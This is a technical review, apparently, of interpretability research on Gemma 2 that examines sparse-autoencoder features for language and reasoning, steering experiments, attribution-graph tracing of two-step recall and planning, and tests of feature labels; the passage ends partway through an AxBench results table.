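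This interpretation is doubtful because each vector measures how a language differs from the others, so the vectors add up to zero when weighted by the amount of text. If most languages share a component, at least one language's vector must point the opposite way. That language could plausibly be English, in which case the shared component might mean little more than "not English".

The paper's measure of sharing has a related weakness. It is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, or roughly the share of variation that lies along one direction. If half the languages pointed one way and half the opposite way, the measure would still reach its maximum of 1, so a high value is not evidence of shared meaning. The paper uses the measure to choose layers for steering, favoring those with a value close to one half, which may work well in practice.

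### Shared meanings and the role of English

None of these results shows that one Gemma 2 feature represents the same concept in several languages. A feature that activates on both French and Spanish text could indicate only that the text is in a Romance language, and nothing about its subject.

Andrylie and colleagues counted 503 features shared between languages in Llama 3.2 1B. Features shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle to late layers, like the language-specific ones, while those shared by nine or more were in the early to middle layers. They see this as support for the idea that a model converts text into a common representation, processes it, and converts the result into the output language.

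But their filters admit only features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in some language. A feature for winter would never fire that often, so the features they counted must represent broader properties, perhaps including punctuation and general grammar. They also cite earlier work on other models that found features for abstract grammatical concepts shared among languages. For Gemma 2, researchers could check whether the same feature fires on a word and its translations but not on unrelated words, and repeat this for a list of words. To test whether the model uses such a feature in both English and French, they could find it and another feature in English, then replace the first with the second in a French sentence.

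English behaves differently from the other languages in Gemma 2. It has the fewest language-specific features in both model sizes, and suppressing them in the 2B model raised English perplexity by only 1.3. Wong and colleagues also found English to be an exception in Llama 3.1 8B, and suggest that its representations are mixed with general concepts. If so, Gemma 2 might process other languages partly through features it mainly uses for English.

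Andrylie and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Dictionaries trained on a lot of English may split it into many narrow features, each of which fires too rarely to pass the 10% filter. Their Llama results fit this explanation. English, German, French, Spanish and Italian were the main languages in the Llama dictionaries' training text, yet all five had fewer language-specific features than the other ten languages. Having few such features may therefore mean that a dictionary covers a language in detail.

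One reason the random-token method finds few English features is that it filters out features that also fire on random strings of tokens. A model's vocabulary contains many English words and word fragments, so a random string usually includes several, and a feature that fires on any English word would be removed. The shortage of English-specific features is therefore weak evidence that Gemma 2 favours English internally.

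### Dictionaries trained mostly on English

Because Gemma Scope was trained mostly on English text, its dictionaries might lack features for other languages or merge several languages into one feature. The shared French and Spanish feature could be the result of a dictionary merging two languages that the model represents separately.

The dictionaries' features recognise about 98% of texts in the 14 languages other than English, and single features can switch Gemma 2's output to Chinese or Japanese. But the language of a text is its easiest property to capture, so the dictionaries could still lack features for Thai grammar or Turkish idioms.

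*Multilingual Steering by Design* compares two sets of dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia in several languages. The researchers trained both with the same amount of text (2.1 billion tokens), architecture and settings. They then built steering vectors from each set and tested them on two tasks. In the first, the prompt asked for a translation into one language while the steering pushed the output towards another, for every pair of 20 languages. The second was to summarise 108 English documents in five languages.

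At the best layers for steering, the multilingual dictionaries did better on every reported measure of language accuracy and output quality. They also did better than Gemma Scope's dictionaries, but that comparison is less informative because the two sets differ in more than the languages of their training text. The gains were smaller for Llama 3.1 8B.

This is good evidence that English-only training loses information that matters for controlling language. It does not show whether features were missing or merged, because each steering vector combines many features. The researchers could test this by finding the closest matches in the English-only dictionary for the French and Spanish features in the multilingual one. Merged features would share a match, while a missing feature would have no close match.

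So far, the studies of Gemma 2 agree on the general pattern but not on specific features, because they used different dictionaries and definitions. Andrylie and colleagues searched MLP outputs, while the other two groups searched the residual stream. Chou and colleagues only required a Spanish feature to distinguish Spanish from English, whereas Deng and colleagues compared each language with nine others. A feature that meets Chou and colleagues' definition could therefore also fire on French, although the model's consistent switch to Spanish makes this less likely for their best features. Comparing the directions of the two groups' top Spanish features at the same layer would be a simple way to check whether they found the same ones, but neither group reports having done it.

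## Features that appear to track reasoning

Researchers can't check a reasoning feature against known labels, as they can a language feature, because the same inference can be worded in many ways, or a model can make it without writing it down. Most searches therefore start from chain-of-thought text, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Two studies report that features found this way improve Gemma 2's mathematics. A third tested similar features more strictly and found none that tracked reasoning.

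### What the contrast can pick up

Researchers usually search for reasoning features the way they search for entity features, but they compare step-by-step solutions with other text. Step-by-step solutions also have a distinctive vocabulary, including "wait", "therefore" and "let", so a feature that fires on "wait" will separate the two sets of text even if it has nothing to do with reconsidering a step. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a writer can abandon one approach and try another without using the word, and that someone asked to wait by an entrance isn't being asked to reconsider anything.

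Steering a feature does not show whether it represents reasoning or only a word. Turning up a "wait" feature may make the model write "wait", and the model then tends to check its work because that is what follows the word in its training text. This could improve its answers even if the feature represents only the word.

Features chosen without a text contrast can also fire on particular words. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses a reward signal to choose features. One of the two features it highlights fires on mathematical terms such as "matrix" and "theta", and the other on words such as "think", "formula" and "must". The paper does not claim that either feature causes reasoning.

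### Steering Gemma 2 towards better mathematics

The best-known positive claim comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They steered three models with dictionary features, only one of which, the 9B chat model, belongs to the Gemma 2 family. For that model they used the 16k Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 9, which was trained on the chat model itself, so they avoided the usual mismatch of applying a base model's dictionary to a chat model.

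For each of 100 maths questions, they had GPT-4.1 write two accounts of the solution. The verbal account described the steps without any symbols or calculations, and the symbolic account gave only the calculations. They then scored each feature:

score = average over the questions of |mean strength in the verbal account − mean strength in the symbolic account|

The subtraction removes features for things like commas, which are about equally active in both accounts. But it would also remove a feature for reasoning itself. Because both accounts work through the same problem, such a feature might have a mean strength of 6 in each and score zero, while a feature for digits, with strengths of 0 and 5, would score 5. The vocabulary problem is made worse because GPT-4.1 was told to use words such as "therefore", "however" and "wait" as often as possible in the verbal account.

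Li and colleagues steered with one high-scoring feature at a time, adding its direction multiplied by its score and by a factor λ. They recommend a λ of at most 0.5, so this is a much gentler edit than the ones in the entity experiments. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Benchmark | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 88.00% | 90.67% | +2.67 |
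| MATH, levels 3 and 4 | 51.07% | 50.64% | −0.43 |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 51.11% | 52.22% | +1.11 |
| MathOAI | 60.20% | 62.60% | +2.40 |

The GSM8K test used a random subset of 300 questions, so the gain amounts to eight more correct answers. That is about one standard error if we treat the two runs as independent. Counting the questions that steering fixed and those it broke would be a more precise test. Li and colleagues used a subset to search for the best features and settings more quickly, which suggests that they tuned the method on the same questions they report results on. They also ranked features using 100 questions from MathOAI, one of the four benchmarks.

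Li and colleagues compared steered Gemma 2 only with the unsteered model. They did not report the usual control with random features. They ran two rival methods, BoostStep and MathNeuro, but only on DeepSeek models. On those models they also tried a direction computed directly from the differences between the two accounts' activations, without a dictionary. In DeepSeek-Llama3-8B, the only model tested with both the features and this simpler direction, the features did no better overall. They tied on GSM8K, trailed by 3.0 points on MATH and 1.9 on MMLU, and led by 0.4 on MathOAI.

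Li and colleagues list three features as suitable for steering Gemma 2 9B. The label they give for one of them, feature 12085, is about scientific concepts, especially cell biology. The label may be wrong, but it does not suggest that the feature is a unit of mathematical reasoning.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, makes a similar claim for the 2B and 9B base models. Xie compared prompts with eight worked examples to prompts with only the question, using features from the last token of the prompt at layer 20 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B. Steering with a single feature led the models to solve problems step by step without examples. According to Xie, this also scored higher on maths benchmarks than steering with the difference of average activations, in a single run.

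Steering at a constant strength tended to produce repetition, such as "Since Since Since", so Xie made the strength fall with each new token t:

strength at token t = α ÷ (1 + ωt)ᵏ

Xie used an α of 600 for the 2B model and reports that the strength drops to about 1 after eight or nine tokens, which is consistent with ω = 1 and k = 3. With those values, the strength would be 600 at the first token, 75 at the second and 22 at the third, so nearly all of the steering falls on the first few words of the answer. Xie compares the effect to adding a guiding word to the prompt, and that comparison seems right. A base model that has started its answer with "Since" will probably go on to explain something, whatever the feature represents.

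Adding the word itself to the prompt is then an obvious control. Xie tried this on another task, getting the 9B chat model to answer in the JSON data format. Adding "JSON" to the end of the prompt worked 67% of the time, steering with the best JSON feature worked 44% of the time, and the difference of averages worked 98% of the time.

### Why a sparse dictionary might prefer cues

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a theoretical reason to expect cue features. They model the activation on reasoning text as the sum of a stable cue, such as the presence of "wait", which always lies along the same direction, and whatever varies between pieces of reasoning, which is spread evenly over many directions.

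The theorem concerns a dictionary that contains all these directions, so a failure cannot come from a missing feature. The sparsity penalty adds to the loss for every direction used. The cue is strong along one direction, so keeping it still lowers the total loss. The variation may be just as large in total, but it contributes so little along each direction that dropping it gives a lower loss than keeping it. As the number of directions grows, the amount of variation that survives shrinks exponentially.

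Ma and colleagues prove this for a penalty on the features' total strength, and a similar result for dictionaries that keep a fixed number of features. Gemma Scope's penalty adds a fixed λ for each active feature, but the same argument applies. Let the cue and the variation each have a squared length of 1, and let λ be 0.04. Using the cue's direction lowers the squared error by 1, which is more than λ, so the dictionary keeps the cue. If the variation is spread over four directions, each accounts for about 0.25 on average, and the dictionary keeps most of it too. With 400 directions, the average falls to about 0.0025, which is less than λ, and the dictionary drops nearly all of the variation.

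The theorem assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, so it does not show that Gemma 2 lacks a reasoning feature. If the model had one direction that was active whenever it reasoned, that direction would behave like the cue and the dictionary would keep it. The variation might also be less even than the theorem assumes. If each passage used only a few strong directions out of the 400, a sparse dictionary would suit that variation well. Ma and colleagues reasonably present the theorem as motivation for their experiments.

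### Three criteria and two tests

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

1. Reasoning specificity. It activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
2. Non-spurious correlation. It does not activate on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
3. Semantic invariance. It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words or a different style.

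They took reasoning text from two collections, s1K (hard maths problems with detailed solutions) and General Inquiry (questions on many subjects with written-out thinking). The other text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They cut every sample to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest strength in it. They then ranked features by Cohen's d:

d = (mean for reasoning text − mean for other text) ÷ pooled standard deviation

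The top 100 features became candidates. Comparing maths solutions with web pages does not isolate reasoning, because the two also differ in subject.

The token-injection test addresses the second criterion. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it activated most strongly in the reasoning text. They inserted a few of these, usually three, into each of 500 samples of web text and compared the results with 500 unaltered samples. They tried eight insertion methods, including putting the tokens at the start, scattering them and inserting short phrases, and classified each feature by the method that increased its activation most. If the difference was statistically significant, they called the feature "token-driven" for a d of at least 0.8, "partially token-driven" for 0.5 to 0.8 and "weakly token-driven" for 0.2 to 0.5. They called the remaining features "context-dependent".

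Injected words have some influence on features in the "weakly" class but may explain little of their activity. If strengths follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.56.

The language model Gemini 3 Pro then searched for counterexamples for the context-dependent features. It read the tokens and passages that activated a feature most strongly and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote texts without reasoning that were meant to activate the feature (false positives) and paraphrases of reasoning that were meant not to (false negatives). A valid false positive had to activate the feature at more than half of its highest strength on reasoning text, and a valid false negative had to stay below 5% of that strength. The search ran for up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and stopped once it had three valid examples of each, after which Gemini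 gave the final verdict on the feature.

### The results for Gemma 2

Ma and colleagues tested one layer in each of two Gemma 2 models, using dictionaries of 16,384 features. The table shows how many features fell into each class, with two Gemma 3 results for comparison. "Reasoning d" is the average effect of real reasoning text on the candidates, and "injection d" is the average effect of the most effective injection.

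| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent | Reasoning d | Injection d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | s1K | 6 | 7 | 23 | 42 | 0.709 | 0.285 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | General Inquiry | 6 | 4 | 33 | 57 | 0.764 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | s1K | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 | 0.636 | 0.281 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General Inquiry | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 | 0.602 | 0.207 |
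| Gemma 3 4B chat, layer 22 | s1K | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 | 0.892 | 1.409 |
| Gemma 3 12B chat, layer 22 | s1K | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 | 0.835 | 0.539 |

The first row adds up to 78, not 100, probably because only 78 candidates also passed the minimum thresholds for effect size, significance and AUROC.

Injected tokens have much less effect in Gemma 2 than in Gemma 3 4B. In the Gemma 2 9B model, they shift the candidate features' activations about 40% as far as real reasoning text does, while in Gemma 3 4B they shift them further than real reasoning text does. Only 6 candidates in each 9B test were fully token-driven, so most of them do not simply detect a word like "wait".

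The paper's headline range of 45% to 90% of features activated by injected tokens comes from Gemma 3 and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For Gemma 2, the shares are 46% and 43% in the 9B model and 56% and 43% in the 2B model. Most of these features in the 9B model are in the "weakly" class.

The difference between the generations may not come from the models' training alone. The Gemma 3 models are chat versions, while the Gemma 2 models appear to be base versions, and the dictionaries come from different releases. The layer also matters. In Gemma 3 12B, the average injection effect on s1K was 1.266 at layer 17 and 0.539 at layer 22. That gap is larger than the one between Gemma 3 12B at layer 22 and Gemma 2 9B. Only one layer was tested in each Gemma 2 model, which is not enough to compare the two families.

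In the counterexample search, Ma and colleagues tested 40 context-dependent features of the 9B model, 20 for each collection, and none passed. Gemini classified all of them as responding to something other than reasoning, 34 with high confidence. The most common explanations were formal academic style, technical vocabulary and phrases in which a writer comments on their own thinking. None of the 40 features tested in the 2B model passed either, and Gemini classified 36 of them with high confidence.

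The two lists for the 9B model contain 99 context-dependent entries, of which 40 were tested. None of those 40 was found to be a genuine feature, but a few of the 59 untested entries could be.

### How hard the tests are to pass

A feature fails the search if Gemini can find a few counterexamples in up to 50 attempts of each kind. Because the search looks for errors without measuring how common they are, a feature that was right about nearly all ordinary text could still fail. Tian and colleagues tested features with excellent labels on new texts and found that features for simpler concepts are imperfect too. Ma and colleagues do not report running the search on a feature whose meaning is well established, such as one for French. Without a feature that passes, we can't tell how much of the failure is specific to reasoning.

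Some of the counterexamples are also open to dispute. In a set that Ma and colleagues published from Gemma 3 4B, one false positive describes someone planning how to pack china, wrapping the plates separately and then cushioning the cups. They count this as text without reasoning, but a feature for planning should activate on it. In another case, the original passage describes a writer first considering the state of AI research and then thinking about its busiest areas. The apparent paraphrase states only that generative AI is advancing quickly. It omits the deliberation, so a feature for deliberation should not activate on it.

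Other counterexamples are convincing. One feature fires on a passage calculating how many stickers Jane has left after giving some away, but not on a paraphrase with the same subtraction that omits "I need to". It also fires on a description of stocking an office break room if the text contains enough words like "first", "next" and "thoroughly".

The Gemma 2 candidates may have been poor from the start. In Gemma 3 4B, a set of top features with an average d of 0.83 had an average AUROC of only 0.667. The Gemma 2 candidates had lower d values, so on average they probably separate reasoning from web text no better than that. If "reliably" is read strictly, many would then fail the first criterion even before the token-injection test.

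Short samples may be part of the reason. Ma and colleagues' description of truncation suggests that the 64 tokens come from the start of each text. If so, the samples mostly contain openings, and a feature that responds to a mistake halfway through a proof would have little chance of appearing. Many of the features in the main experiments responded to phrases that begin solutions, such as "We are given" or "I need to figure out".

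A more basic limitation is that Gemma 2 was processing s1K solutions it had not written. Google did not train it as a reasoning model that produces long solutions with self-correction. A feature could be active whenever Gemma 2 works something out, yet be no more active on someone else's written solution than on other text. Another feature could respond to the style of such solutions and have no part in how Gemma 2 solves problems. Neither the contrastive method nor the tests that Ma and colleagues built on it can tell these cases apart.

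Ma and colleagues ran their steering experiment only on Gemma 3 12B, so it does not fill this gap. Amplifying three top features to twice their highest natural strength lowered accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They summarise the results as minimal changes or degradations, but 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. An edit that strong probably stopped the model from answering properly, so the experiment does not contradict the small gains that Li and colleagues found with a much weaker edit.

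### Whether one feature on one token is the right unit

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. They accept that information about reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning. Backtracking, for example, takes at least a sentence to express, while each Gemma Scope feature describes one token position. The activation at that position can still carry information from earlier tokens. A computation with several steps may also involve different features at different layers, and researchers study such computations by tracing circuits.

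Wang and colleagues responded to the critique by training dictionaries on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They used layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and compared these dictionaries with two kinds of token-level dictionary trained on the same text. After they removed the cue words, the passage-level dictionary still detected backtracking with a recall of 66%, while both token-level dictionaries fell below 5%. Recall does not count false alarms, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the failures come partly from token-level dictionaries rather than from the information being absent from the model. Nobody has yet trained a passage-level dictionary for Gemma 2, so this explanation is untested there.

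Evidence from models trained to reason has similar problems. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which can write out its thinking or skip it. They suppressed the three features with the highest total activity while the model was thinking. The model became worse at formatting its mathematics and final answers, and suppressing one of the features made it write longer, more repetitive text with more comments on its own thinking. The most active feature was nearly as strong on hard problems (73.9) as on easy ones (75.2). It could mark the thinking mode or be part of writing any mathematical text, and the damage to formatting fits either explanation.

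Researchers could test this more directly on Gemma 2 itself. They could collect the 9B chat model's own correct solutions and shuffle the sentences in each one. This would keep the words but break the argument, so the activation of a feature that tracks the argument should change, while that of a vocabulary feature should hardly change. They could then ablate any feature that passed, at its normal strength, and check whether this increases errors more on multi-step problems than on recall questions.

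## Tracing two-step recall and planning through Gemma 2 2B

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could first work out the state and then recall its capital. A single feature can represent at most one of these steps, so researchers trace how features in earlier layers activate features in later ones. They often use Gemma 2 2B because Lieberum and colleagues trained transcoders for all its MLP layers as part of Gemma Scope. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) later added two sets of cross-layer transcoders and an open-source library for tracing.

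### How a trace works

Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from that MLP's input. Each Gemma Scope transcoder predicts the output of one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder also helps predict the outputs of all later MLPs.

To trace the model's computation on a prompt, the library replaces every MLP with its transcoder plus an error term, which is the MLP's true output on that prompt minus the transcoder's prediction. The error terms make the altered model's output exactly match the original's, but only on that prompt.

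The library then freezes the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps. Without these sources of nonlinearity, a feature's value before its activation function is a constant plus a sum of contributions from input tokens, earlier features and error terms. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which traces Gemma 3 4B, writes the contribution of a source s to a target t as

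A = a × w

where a is the strength of s. The weight w combines the decoder direction of s, the frozen path between the two features and the encoder direction of t. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 6, attention passes on half of its signal, and what arrives matches the encoder of an "Austin" feature with a weight of 0.4. The contribution is 6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the "Austin" feature has a value of 3, the "Texas" feature supplies 40% of it.

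The library works backwards from the most likely next words and calculates these contributions for thousands of features. The resulting graph is too dense to read, so researchers prune it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) kept the nodes that accounted for 80% of the total influence on the output and the links that accounted for 98%. They then labelled the remaining features by looking at the texts and output words associated with them, and grouped similar ones. The last step is to change a group's strength and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

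### What the graph leaves out

An error term contributes to later features, but the graph doesn't show what produced it. If the transcoder has no feature for an intermediate step, that step becomes part of the error term. A graph in which much of the influence comes from error terms may therefore miss an important part of the computation.

Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such missing features in Qwen3 models. Chinese uses measure words between a number and a noun, like "loaves" in "two loaves of bread". The graphs often lacked features for specific measure words. When the researchers changed the features for the upcoming noun, the model often switched to a different measure word, but the effect was only about half as large when they held later features fixed. Later MLPs must therefore have contributed to this effect, even where the transcoders had no feature for the measure word.

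Because attention is frozen, the graph also leaves out why a head attended to a token, though it includes the information the head copied from that token. Ferrando and colleagues proposed that the unknown-entity feature works by reducing later heads' attention to a name, and a graph of this kind would omit that effect.

### From Dallas to Austin

Hanna and colleagues traced the 2B base model's answer to "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They labelled five groups of features by hand:

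| Group | Token where it is active | Layers (one feature in each) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| State | "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| Preposition followed by a place name | "is" | 18, 19 |
| Capital cities | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

The prompt never mentions Texas, so the third group looks like the intermediate step. The same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas had a corresponding group for California. To test whether these groups determine the answer, the researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 in the Dallas prompt and set the California features to ten times their original strength. These were the five most likely next words:

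| Before the edit | Probability | After the edit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
| the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

(The chart of these results words the prompt slightly differently, as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in".)

The switch to Sacramento is more informative than a drop in Austin's probability alone, because it suggests that the later layers combine the new state with the request for a capital. If the edit had only made the model favour words related to California, "California" or "Los" would have been just as natural. But "San" probably begins the name of another Californian city, so part of the effect may be a general shift towards words related to California.

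The edit also gave features negative strengths, far outside their normal range, which never goes below zero. It therefore doesn't show how much of Austin's original 44% came through the Texas features. Dallas and Austin often appear in the same texts, so the model might also connect them directly. Setting the Texas features to zero, without adding California, would help separate this direct route from the one through Texas, but Hanna and colleagues report only the combined edit and don't compare it with edits to random features.

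It is unclear which transcoders produced the published graph. Hanna and colleagues say they used their cross-layer set with 2.5 million features, or about 96,000 per layer. But all 21 feature numbers in the graph are below 16,384, which would be nearly impossible by chance with a set that large. The numbers are consistent with either Gemma Scope's transcoders or a smaller cross-layer set listed in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which has 426,000 features, or about 16,384 per layer.

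A second example definitely used the original Gemma Scope transcoders. For the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), the graph had separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish or other non-English text. The model normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When the researchers multiplied the strength of the Spanish features by −2, it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed but the sport did not, which suggests that the 2B model handles the two at least partly separately.

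### From one graph to the model

The Dallas result is good evidence that the 2B model can find a capital by first identifying the state a city is in, but it doesn't show how often the model does so. Hanna and colleagues chose the prompt because earlier work had found the same intermediate step in Claude, Anthropic's much larger model, and they do not report a success rate over other cities. Researchers could get a fairer estimate by tracing one city in each state, including obscure cities, and swapping states at normal feature strengths.

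As *DifFRACT* (2026) explains, a link in the graph between two transcoder features is the same for every input if it passes only through MLPs. A link through attention depends on where the heads attend in the prompt. The Dallas example needs attention to carry information from "Dallas" to "is", so that link could be much weaker in a sentence with a different structure.

The graph can also change with the dictionary. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) compared transcoder results for Gemma 2 2B with a circuit built from SAEs, using a question about who won the German basketball league in 2022 and 2024. The two overlapped in the later layers, but the SAE circuit lacked features in layers 4 to 7 that the transcoder analysis linked to dates. Because the comparison used one question and a different tracing method, it doesn't show which result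 better reflects the model.

Cross-layer transcoders may also misrepresent how the model computes. *Circuit-Diff* cites a 2026 post by Lange and others whose title claims that training these transcoders encourages unfaithful circuits. This could happen if, for example, a single early feature writes to many later layers, because that incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than having a separate feature in each. The graph would then contain one step where the model takes several.

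Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs for individual prompts into an account of a whole task. Grouping features by hand also limits how many graphs researchers can study. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes automating the grouping. *CodeCircuit* (2026) takes a statistical approach. It builds many graphs for the 2B chat model, using the original Gemma Scope transcoders for the base model, and labels each graph by whether the code was correct.

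### Planning or improvising

Planning, in this research, means that a model represents a word well before writing it and chooses the words in between to lead up to it. A model that improvises settles on the word only when it gets there. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for both in the 2B base and chat models, using Gemma Scope's SAEs for MLP outputs and no transcoders. They count a feature as planning if it passes two tests:

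1. Its direction favours a token that the model will write later, according to the logit lens.
2. Subtracting that direction at an earlier point changes the next token and at least one other token before the planned one, and removes the planned token from the output.

A feature counts as improvisation if it passes the first test but affects the output only immediately before the token. The researchers excluded cases where the planned token was already in the prompt or the edited output was nonsense.

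The poetry example was a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the 2B chat model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both tests, and the features favouring "habit" mattered only when "habit" was the next word. Earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the second line of the same couplet.

Of 60 Python tasks that the chat model solved, Nainani and colleagues classified the model as planning in 13 and improvising in 11, and left 36 unclassified. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second value, which has index 1 in Python. Suppressing features that made "1" more likely caused the model to close a bracket early and leave out the instruction to sort by that value.

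The second test is weaker than it looks, because changing one token can change everything after it. Once the model closes the bracket, the "1" has no place to appear, whatever the suppressed features represented. Suppressing random features would also remove the "1" if it made the model close the bracket, but the researchers did not report such a control.

Another example can't be planning in the way they describe. The task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, and they trace the plan for the "2" in the formula back to a layer 0 feature on the word "find". Judging by its position, this is the "find" in "Write a function to find", which comes before the prompt names the number. Gemma 2 can't use later tokens when it processes a word, so the feature can't contain a plan for that formula.

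Nainani and colleagues may also have applied the dictionaries incorrectly. They describe the dictionaries as TopK SAEs for MLP outputs before normalisation, but Lieberum and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on the outputs after normalisation. If the experiment has the same mismatch as the description, the feature strengths are unreliable.

The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, it had some features favouring the correct "2" and others favouring an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the right formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that chat training refines planning that already exists. But the planning tasks may have been harder, and the chat model scored perfectly on both groups because the tasks were selected from those it could solve.

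### Planning and model size

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found planning in all 23 models they tested, from 1B to 32B parameters, without using a dictionary. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they subtracted the average activations at the end of lines with one sound from the average for the other, then added 1.5 times this difference at a single token. In most models, steered lines ended in the new sound about as often as unsteered lines ended in the original one.

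Changing the last word's representation is not enough to establish planning, because it may only change the model's representation of the sound to match. In a more convincing test, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. It supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the rest of the second line had set up that rhyme.

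Their most detailed results are for the Gemma 2 9B chat model. After a line ending in "brick", it wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering towards the sound of "rain" changed the last words to "sun and rain". Two attention heads, head 3 at layer 30 and head 15 at layer 31, carried most of the effect. The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred the new continuation to the old one, which was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. Giving only these two heads their steered outputs raised it to 4.61, which recovers

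(4.61 + 2.6) ÷ (5.48 + 2.6) ≈ 89%

of the change. In the other three couplets, the share was between 59% and 93%.

These findings need not contradict the carrot couplet. Nainani and colleagues looked for features favouring one particular word, while Maar and colleagues count preparation for any word with the right sound as planning. The 2B model's circuit for "habit" included features for speech sounds, which would fail Nainani and colleagues' test even if they guided the whole line.

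Hanna and Ameisen found that planning depended more strongly on size in Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, using transcoders trained for those models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". The 14B model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". Steering features for a sound changed the final rhyme of couplets in the 8B and 14B models, but the new wording before the rhyme did not make it easier to produce.

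That last test may have missed some planning. The researchers kept steering towards the new rhyme while they measured the effect of the wording, so the steering could already supply the rhyme, leaving little for the wording to add. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which made the model depend on the wording alone.

Where a model stores the rhyme may also depend on its size. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) decoded the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, but only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information. The others kept using the rhyming word at the end of the first line. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. If Gemma 2 2B works like the smaller models, it can attend to "grab it" when it produces the rhyme, without having to store one before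 starting the line.

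## Whether features do what their labels say

Researchers named the "Texas" group in the Dallas trace after the texts that activate it, as they did most features in the Gemma 2 literature. Such a label describes when a feature fires, but researchers often assume it also describes what the feature makes the model do, and confirm this with one steering experiment. Tests on hundreds of Gemma 2 features show that labels are often a poor guide to how features affect the model's behavior.

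### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Gemma Scope features could detect the concepts in their labels in text and make the model write about them. It used 500 labels from each of four dictionaries, applied to layers 10 and 20 of the 2B chat model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B chat model. The 2B dictionaries were trained on the base model. The labels came from Neuronpedia, and GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini had written most of them.

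For the detection test, GPT-4o-mini wrote replies that included the concept, and the Gemma model wrote ordinary replies without it. The test set also included harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, one might mention a bank that lends money.

For the steering test, the model answered ten general instructions per concept while the researchers added the feature's direction at 14 different strengths. They chose the best strength on half of the instructions and scored the other half. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

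score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three is zero, the whole score is zero, so a good answer that never mentions the concept gets the same score as gibberish.

The other methods included prompts written by GPT-4o-mini, two kinds of fine-tuning (LoRA and LoReFT), and ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to both detect and steer. The trained methods used up to 144 examples per concept. The steering columns average scores across the two layers tested in each model.

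| Method | Detection (AUROC, both models) | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.64 | 0.59 |
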